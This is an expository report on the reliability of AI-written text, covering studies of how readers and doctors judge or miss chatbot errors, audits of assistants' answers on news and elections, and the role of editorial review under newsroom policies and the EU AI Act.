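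*Illusory implications* describes another possible explanation of the illusory truth effect, besides fluency. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people first believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. Both accounts predict that a reader who doesn't stop to check will believe too much.

### Cues that work for human writers

Fluent writing can be real evidence when a person wrote it. A clerk who doesn't know the deadline may write vaguely, get the name of the form wrong or leave typing errors, because a lack of knowledge or care can affect both the facts and the prose. How much a reader can learn from this depends on how much more often right answers are well written than wrong ones:

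$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{wrong})} .$$

Suppose half the answers from an office are right, and that 90 percent of the right answers but only 30 percent of the wrong ones are well written. A well-written answer then has a 75 percent chance of being right. A language model writes nearly all its answers well, whether they are right or wrong. If half its answers are right, a well-written one has only about a 50 percent chance of being right.

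*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. GPT-3.5's replies scored significantly higher for readability and empathy, but there was no significant difference in accuracy. A reader who judged accuracy by readability would have trusted the model's replies too much compared with the doctors'.

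### Longer explanations and hedging phrases

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. Each of 301 participants in the United States received 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. They saw the model's explanation, but not the probability it had given its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

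If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, someone who is only guessing will have more confidence in the right one half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had more confidence in the right answer 59 to 60 percent of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

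People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of their sets right, so people used to a more accurate chatbot would start out too confident. But this doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

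In a second experiment, the researchers paired each answer with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or similar words, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People trusted answers more with each step up in stated certainty. They also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers above wrong ones 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with only the answer and the statement of certainty, a difference that could easily be chance.

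The researchers had assigned the phrases regardless of how confident the model was. When they kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's probability, people's trust followed the models' accuracy more closely.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions. They could tell from an honest hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. A voter who gets such a hedge about a deadline is better off, because she can call the county office to check.

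### The Oxford medical trial

People in that study had to judge a finished explanation, but someone talking to a chatbot can ask it more questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation helps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

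The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 percent of the time on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

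| | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Mentioned by the model in conversation | Named by the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because the model didn't get the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. A doctor would have asked about them, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

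Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their answers about half the time or more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This fits with what Steyvers and colleagues found, but the practical problem is different because many of these participants had been given a right answer and didn't use it.

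The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second participant could not have known from the answer that a slightly different message might have produced the opposite advice.

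The trial ran in the autumn of 2024, so it can't show how people do with current models. Participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms for £2.25, and a person in pain might describe her own more fully. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring, which accepted a list if any condition on it was relevant and so favored longer lists. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Newer models may ask better questions, but developers can't confirm this just by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried that, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

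### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Expertise might be expected to solve much of this problem. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. In a simulation, each doctor went through 18 messages from fictitious patients, with a reply to each that an AI system had drafted, and could edit the reply before sending it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they were:

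- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 35 to 45 percent sent each faulty draft unchanged. Five doctors caught the error involving ketoacidosis.

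At least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A record that someone edited a text is therefore weak evidence that they checked its facts.

Of the 20 doctors, 19 found the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the system, and 15 considered the drafts safe to use.

Biro and colleagues explain the missed errors mainly by how people work with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Automation complacency is the related tendency to monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems. Since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, the doctors may have become less careful as they went along. They may also have been tired, or a plausible diagnosis in the draft may have kept them from thinking of another one. The experiment can't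 distinguish between these explanations.

The study also can't show how many errors the drafts caused, because all 20 doctors had drafts and there was no comparison group writing their own replies. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, but they probably wouldn't have misspelled the drug's name in the same way. With only 20 doctors, a miss rate of 65 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 43 to 82 percent. The doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because they had no other patients waiting.

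If complacency does increase with reliability, reviewers will miss a larger share of a better model's errors, but fewer errors could still get through overall. For example, if a model's error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 50 to 80 percent, the share of messages that reach patients with an error falls from 10 to 4 percent.

### Whether correcting a draft saves time

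Careful review also takes time, which the drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's July 2026 press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and reports that doctors "may spend more time editing responses than it would take to write them".

The study itself didn't time anyone. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing a draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician had written. They used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data, and their three test sets contained 300, 100 and 300 messages. A small language model, trained for the purpose, matched the sentences in the two replies. If $M$ is the amount of matching content, $D$ the content to delete from the draft and $A$ the content to add,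 then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{M}{M+D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M}{M+A},$$

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt about what good replies contain, scored 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues take this to mean that its drafts would reduce a clinician's edits by about 26 percent.

One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another's, scored only 0.24, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is full of mistakes. A low score probably also overstates how much a doctor would edit the draft, since she might accept a sound reply that she would have written differently.

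The study is more informative about what the drafts contained. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of content for three small open models, before and after the researchers trained them on examples of good replies.

| | Clinicians | Models, untrained | Models, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
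| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The untrained models usually gave an assessment where a clinician would often have asked a question first. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer can't find this kind of error by checking the draft sentence by sentence, because the error is a missing question.

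Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, thinks that a doctor who has to change 75 percent of a draft may be better off starting from scratch. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors change less than 30 percent of the text. Colleagues have told him that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth lists measuring actual editing time as future work.

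Researchers at New York University measured response times. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which reviewing and editing might offset. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In the trials at working clinics, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden. The evidence so far supports a small time saving at best, and doesn't show that correcting drafts generally takes longer than writing replies.

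### Measures that might help people catch errors

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that repetition doesn't make statements seem truer if people think about accuracy when they first read them. A newsroom could apply this by asking a reviewer whether each claim is true before asking her to improve the wording. Even without the effect of repetition, she could miss a false claim, because reading for accuracy won't help her recognise ketoacidosis if she has never heard of it.

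Another approach is to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI. For example, a doctor might have to write down her own diagnosis before she sees the draft. This would probably have helped with the child's ketoacidosis, but she would have to do much of the work the draft was meant to save her.

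A product could also send only doubtful answers to a reviewer. The matched hedging phrases show that people can use a model's confidence, but that confidence is an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), confidence signals typically rank a right answer above a wrong one 70 to 85 percent of the time on realistic factual questions. In the paper's worked example, a model gets 25 percent of its answers wrong, and reducing that to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers would withhold more than half of the right ones too.

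Out of 100 answers, 75 are right and 25 are wrong. If the system releases at most 37 right answers, it can also release about two wrong ones, which leaves at least 61 for a person to check. At three minutes each, that takes about three hours, compared with five hours for checking everything. The saving is modest, and it depends on the reviewer catching every error she is sent. At the miss rates in Biro's simulation, she would miss most of them.

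None of these studies measured both how many more errors people caught with a safeguard and how much longer they took. An organisation that wants to know how much extra time better review would take will probably have to plant errors in its own drafts and time its reviewers.

The experiment should also count how often reviewers reject something correct. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. The doctors with the model apparently didn't make full use of its good suggestions. Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious could reduce the errors they let through and still lead to worse diagnoses if they also reject more correct suggestions.

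### An experienced editor with time and sources

These experiments apply less to professional editors than to hurried readers. Steyvers and colleagues told participants who got trivia questions not to look anything up, and most of the people who got multiple-choice questions lacked specialist knowledge. An editor with Pennsylvania's official election calendar can check a date against it instead of judging from the wording. The Oxford control group, who could choose their own sources, were better at naming conditions than the people with chatbots, although they were not experts and nobody asked them to check a text.

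Biro's doctors are the closest comparison, because they knew the subject and had the authority to change the text. Their results give good reason to doubt that expertise alone is enough to catch errors. But their job was to answer patients, and they may have read the drafts mainly to check that they were acceptable. An editor whose job is to find mistakes might check the same drafts claim by claim. None of these studies measured how many more errors she would find, or how many she would still find at the end of a long day.

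Fluency could still affect which statements an editor checks. She rarely has time to verify every statement in a long article, so she looks up the ones that seem doubtful. In a human writer's draft, she may find errors by looking where a paragraph is clumsy or an attribution is vague. In a model's draft, she would do better to choose by the kind of claim and the harm an error could do, and check every date, dose and name, however convincing the sentence around it.

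## Audits of assistants in public use

Auditors estimate how often assistants such as ChatGPT get things wrong by asking them ordinary questions and checking the answers against sources they trust. Most of the audited assistants could search the web, unlike the models in closed-book tests, so an error may come from the search rather than the model.

### Journalists as judges

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the project. The broadcasters asked a shared set of 30 questions that had come from audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?", in 14 languages. In each prompt, they told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. Journalists then judged more than 3,000 answers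 for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45 percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, appeared in 31 percent of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers. The other three assistants had a significant issue of any kind in about 34 percent of theirs. The rate of major accuracy problems was between 18 and 22 percent for all four assistants.

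The broadcasters compete with assistants for readers and want more control over how developers use their reports, so they had some reason to judge strictly. They also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reports. Few ordinary users ask for that, so the instruction may have raised the sourcing figure.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share with a significant issue in the BBC's own results fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237. That drop is too large to put down to chance, although the method and the product versions also changed somewhat. Accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance with samples of this size.

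### Questions about the same day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they took new articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and had a language model turn them into questions with five possible answers. The resulting 2,100 questions were about details such as a figure, a place or a speaker's exact words.

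Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent and GPT-5 85.0 percent. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0 percent correctly. Much of this accuracy came from search. With search turned off, accuracy on the North American questions fell to between 51 and 61 percent.

The five answer options also raised accuracy. On one extra day, the researchers asked the questions both with and without them, and accuracy was 87 percent with the options and about 71 percent without. Experiments on invented facts had also shown that models pick out a right answer more readily than they produce one. People asking a chatbot about the news don't supply answers to choose from, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience. However, the questions required finer detail than most people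 want, and the researchers had no results for people answering the same questions with a search engine.

The chatbots' accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and between 89 and 91 percent in the other languages. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbots' searches found English sources that put the figure at 10 to 12 percent. The researchers sent their questions from servers in the United States, which may have biased the searches towards English pages.

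### The same 22 questions for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 to test whether their answers stayed correct. One question was whether voters need identification. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Full Fact found the answers mostly correct and resistant to well-established myths.

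Some answers changed from one day to the next. When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Auditors who ask each question only once record whichever answer comes up and can't see this variation.

Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, thought the main problem was that answers sounded equally confident whether they were correct, out of date, or about something that hadn't happened yet. This is his description rather than a measurement, but it fits the finding that models hedge only about a quarter of their wrong answers. If he is right, the tone gives users no warning when an answer is wrong.

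### Election answers and an eightfold spread

Before the US elections of November 2026, several organisations checked chatbots' answers to voters' questions. Forum AI, which discovered the error about the Pennsylvania deadline, found factual errors in almost 40 percent of answers. It had found a similar rate in May, when it tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about news topics, including elections. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives an error rate of nearly 36 percent for the election answers in that study. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found errors in 32.5 percent of answers, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

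Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. NPR reports that in October only 5.1 percent of their answers had a clear factual error. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on questions about voting in ten states, and the results fell in between.

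| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, autumn | At least one factual error | almost 40% |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, May | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Brennan Center | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| ISD, in English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| ISD, in English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
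| IFPG, all questions | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all questions | Clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, how to vote | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

Much of the difference between audits comes from scoring, because even within one audit the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. ISD's researchers classed an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but it left out something a voter needed, such as a required step. Counting incomplete answers as failures more than doubled the failure rate. Forum AI's May figure rises from 36 to 90 percent when bias and poor sources count as well.

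Even two auditors who both count factual errors can get very different rates from the same answers if one checks more of each answer. Suppose each claim has a probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others. If the auditor checks $n$ claims in an answer, she finds at least one error with probability

$$1 - (1-e)^n .$$

If $e$ is 2 percent, an auditor who checks the three main claims finds an error in about 6 percent of answers, and one who checks 25 claims finds one in about 40 percent. Forum AI and IFPG could therefore both be right, though this doesn't show that they differed in this way. A longer answer is also more likely to count as wrong, even if each sentence is as reliable as before.

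An audit's results also depend on which questions it asks. In the EBU's study, the share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9 percent, on a question about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, to 48 percent, on whether Trump was starting a trade war. ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its researchers warn against treating their figures as typical of the country. Forum AI found that chatbots did worse on questions about how to vote than on questions about candidates.

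Results also depend on which chatbots are tested. On voting questions, IFPG found wrong or outdated information in one in three of Claude's answers, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven chatbots got the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent. In ISD's audit, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 89 percent for GPT-5.5 to 61 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice wrongly gave election day as 4 November.

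The IFPG and ISD audits had fairly similar results where they measured roughly the same thing. On questions about how to vote, 13.9 percent of answers in IFPG's audit and 12 percent in ISD's were inaccurate or outdated. The audits tested different chatbots in different months, so some of the agreement may be luck, but about 13 percent is a better guess for such questions than 5 or 40 percent. In Spanish, ISD's figure was 18 percent.

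### What the developers object to

Developers have mostly objected to how auditors accessed their systems. An application programming interface (API) lets a program send questions directly to a model, which makes it practical to collect thousands of answers. But a developer's consumer app may have instructions, filters and election safeguards that the API lacks. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may have been missing because IFPG had used the API for part of its research. IFPG replied that it had compared the API with the consumer app in an internal study and found similar results. ISD used APIs for five of its six models, which de la Fuente and colleagues list among their study's limitations. Suzgun and colleagues also used APIs, with web search turned on.

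The objection could matter a great deal for a particular product. For example, testing ChatGPT through the API might miss the voting deadlines that the app gets from Democracy Works.

A separate trial by Full Fact recorded 39 major errors over five months, many of them about fake or mislabelled images. Google objected to the trial, in which two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI complained that some prompts linked to social media posts without including the image or video itself.

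A later retest is weak evidence of what users saw at the time, because fact-checkers may since have published a correction that the chatbot can find, or the company may have fixed that answer. AFP reports that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated a false allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked about it. When AFP asked later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers.

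How testers accessed the assistants cannot explain every error, because the broadcasters used the ordinary consumer versions and still found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers. Developers could help resolve the question by regularly publishing error rates for their consumer products, as the EBU has asked.

### Known falsehoods and new ones

Most audits compare chatbots with a perfect answer, but a voter who doesn't use a chatbot will use something else, such as a search engine. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with such alternatives for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed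 it. All six chatbots challenged the premise.

Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a page of search results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and in most cases Bing's didn't debunk the story.

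The rule was lenient toward search engines, which could pass with one good link among several bad ones. It was also lenient toward chatbots whose warnings few people would reach. For example, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a French magazine's reporting and included a warning only in the sixth paragraph. Google called the questions rare and unrepresentative. The test covers only 30 questions, all in English, but it is good evidence that a chatbot can be a better place to start than a list of links.

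NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January. That is not very different from a failure rate of about a quarter. It sounds worse mainly because it is given without a search engine's rate for comparison.

Four chatbots that answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly did much worse when Suzgun and colleagues altered questions about real news stories. For example, one article said that the White House had started or completed 53 percent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the percentage according to the Heritage Foundation. The chatbots could choose one of five figures or reply that there wasn't enough information.

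| | Right answer despite the false premise | False premise noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The scoring is a little harsh, because the best answer for someone really asking that question would give the figure of 53 percent and correct its source, which none of the options allowed. But GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of the false premises without comment. Claude often noticed the mistake but still chose a wrong answer.

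This result probably differs from NPR's because other people had already refuted the propaganda. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories, and anyone searching for the monastery could find reports of who had shelled it. Nobody had written an article explaining that the Heritage Foundation was not the source of the 53 percent, so the chatbot had to find the discrepancy by comparing the question with the report. ISD's audit fits this pattern. Its leading questions repeated familiar claims about voting machines and noncitizen voters, and no model affirmed more than 4 percent of them in English.

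Full Fact's five-month trial gives more direct evidence, because Full Fact asked the chatbots the same questions before and after publishing its own articles. Several chatbots gave corrected answers afterwards, some of which cited the new article. Grok's first answer included the claim that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said Britain had lost its "moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer no longer included that claim but stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

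### Which errors bear on grasp

Most of the factual errors in these audits fall into one of four kinds. The correct information is in the last column.

| Kind of error | Example | Correct information |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Perplexity: Czech law prohibits surrogacy | Czech law doesn't regulate it |
| Stale fact | DeepSeek, 15 September 2026: Keir Starmer is prime minister | Andy Burnham took over in July |
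| Right fact, wrong context | Gemini: 12,210 people reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026 | That count includes 1 August |
| False attribution | ChatGPT: Volodymyr Zelensky called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said it |

A factual error is usually weak evidence of whether a model understands what it states. Claude listed "former school superintendent" among the qualifications of Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, because it had confused him with someone else. A campaign volunteer could make the same mistake by opening the wrong web page.

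A stale fact normally shows only that the information is old. A sailor out of contact since June would also have named Starmer in September. The exception is an answer that also contains the newer information. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April. It stated the fact that ruled out its answer but didn't draw the conclusion, which is a failure of grasp in the working sense used here.

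The most informative errors are those that put a correct fact in the wrong context. Gemini calculated small-boat arrivals for January to June by subtracting July's 2,316 from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. A tired person could make the same mistake, so it is only mild evidence of a lack of understanding. Gemini's claim that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items" is stronger evidence. According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Traffickers don't pay customs duty, so someone who understood what a tariff is would probably have noticed that the claim made little sense. The Pennsylvania answer, which swapped deadlines, is another error of this kind.

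Some false attributions name the wrong speaker. The page that ChatGPT cited for the minerals deal named Svyrydenko correctly, so the model had access to the right name but still attributed the words to someone else. Other errors involve the wording. In the EBU's study, 12 percent of the answers with direct quotations had significant problems with them. A union leader had said that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying that they couldn't withstand "drastic pay reductions". The new wording keeps her meaning, so it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood her. It does suggest that the model hadn't taken into account that readers expect a quotation to give the speaker's exact words.

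Auditors chose these cases as worth describing, so they don't show how common each kind is. Suzgun and colleagues' classification of all 1,497 errors in their main test is a better guide. In 71.5 percent of the errors, the chatbot had found either no useful source or one with different details. Another 9.2 percent were malformed responses. The remaining 19 percent, about 2 percent of all answers, are the best candidates for failures of understanding, because the model had relevant evidence but overrode it, misread it, or attached it to the wrong person, date or condition.

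The 2 percent is a rough estimate, because the three language models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5 percent of them. Search errors can also reflect poor understanding, since a chatbot chooses its own search terms and which pages to rely on. Someone who understood that the question was about Indian sailors this year might have rejected a page with an older figure. Multiple-choice questions with true premises also rarely expose a model's failure to notice a conflict, which was common in the test with false premises.

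### Answering regardless

None of the audits tested the same question with different stakes, so they provide less evidence about whether assistants take the consequences of an error into account. They do show that assistants rarely decline to answer. In the EBU's study, refusals made up only 0.5 percent of responses, down from 3 percent in the BBC's earlier round. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a British audit in which the Open Data Institute used more than 22,000 prompts on subjects such as taxes and benefits. The institute's researchers found that models rarely responded that they didn't know and tried to answer every question, even when the answer was incomplete or wrong.

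In one of those answers, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly stated that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. In IFPG's audit, 5.9 percent of answers contained an error that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Forum AI found more errors on voting rules than on candidates' careers, although an assistant that weighed those consequences would be expected to check voting rules more carefully or decline to answer more often. But voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so an assistant could have been more careful with them and still made more mistakes.

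## What editorial oversight is meant to supply, and where it has failed

A voter who asks a chatbot for a deadline gets whatever date the system produces. A local newspaper that prints the deadline normally has an editor, who can call the county office before publication, hold the article if nobody answers, and print a correction if the date is wrong. European law on AI-written text and the rules for lawyers both rely on somebody doing this work. Newspapers and law firms have still let through many errors that a person was supposed to catch.

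### What an editor adds to a draft

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), the companion to the BBC and EBU audit, describes a good answer to a news question as one that is accurate, gives the necessary context, separates opinion from fact and cites sources that a reader can check. It describes checkable sources as important because assistants' answers involve "no direct human editorial oversight".

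In one of their examples, the BBC asked ChatGPT whether to worry about bird flu. The answer stated that regions such as Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up prevention zones that required people to keep poultry indoors. In fact, all of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors at the time. If a reporter pasted that sentence into an article, an editor would have several chances to deal with it:

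1. She opens the BBC article that ChatGPT cited and finds that the claim isn't there. The government's list of current restrictions then tells her that it is false.
2. She asks what the sentence leaves out. "Shropshire is in a prevention zone" would be true, but readers in Kent still wouldn't learn that they are in one too.
3. She thinks about who might act on it. Someone in Shropshire who shuts her hens in for nothing loses little, but someone in Kent who concludes that no rules apply might skip precautions that protect her neighbours' birds.
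4. If she can't confirm the rules before the deadline, she cuts the sentence or holds the article.
5. If the sentence gets into print anyway, she corrects it and adds a note about what was wrong, since earlier readers may already have acted on it.
6. When a farmer complains, she or her publisher has to explain how the mistake happened.

Software can help with some of this, such as by checking whether a cited page contains a claim. But withholding, correcting and answering for a text require authority over the publication, which a better draft doesn't provide.

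Comparing a sentence with its source isn't always enough, either. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, so an editor who checked only the figures would have passed the sentence. But only 29 of the events had enough data for a conclusion. Climate change had therefore intensified 86 percent of the events that researchers could assess, while a reader of ChatGPT's sentence would have calculated 11 percent.

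A true statement can also be wrong to publish. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian trial, although Norwegian news outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age. Yezza and colleagues quote Norway's press code, which says reports on family disputes, child welfare cases or court cases should not, as a general rule, identify children. A fact-checker could confirm the name without noticing any problem.

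Newsroom AI policies add rules about how a text was written. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material, so they have to check it as they would a tip from a stranger. The Australian news site Crikey has a stricter policy, and took down a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT while editing them. An editor can enforce the AP's rule by asking for sources, but a ban like Crikey's depends largely on writers admitting they used AI.

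### Review as a substitute for a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

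Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2026, review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts (European Commission, 2026). Editorial control means that a responsible editor can in practice approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Checking the spelling, having an editorial policy or giving cursory approval is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

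For example, an AI-written public safety warning qualifies if an official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility for it. Articles don't qualify if a second AI system reviews them and a human editor only checks the grammar.

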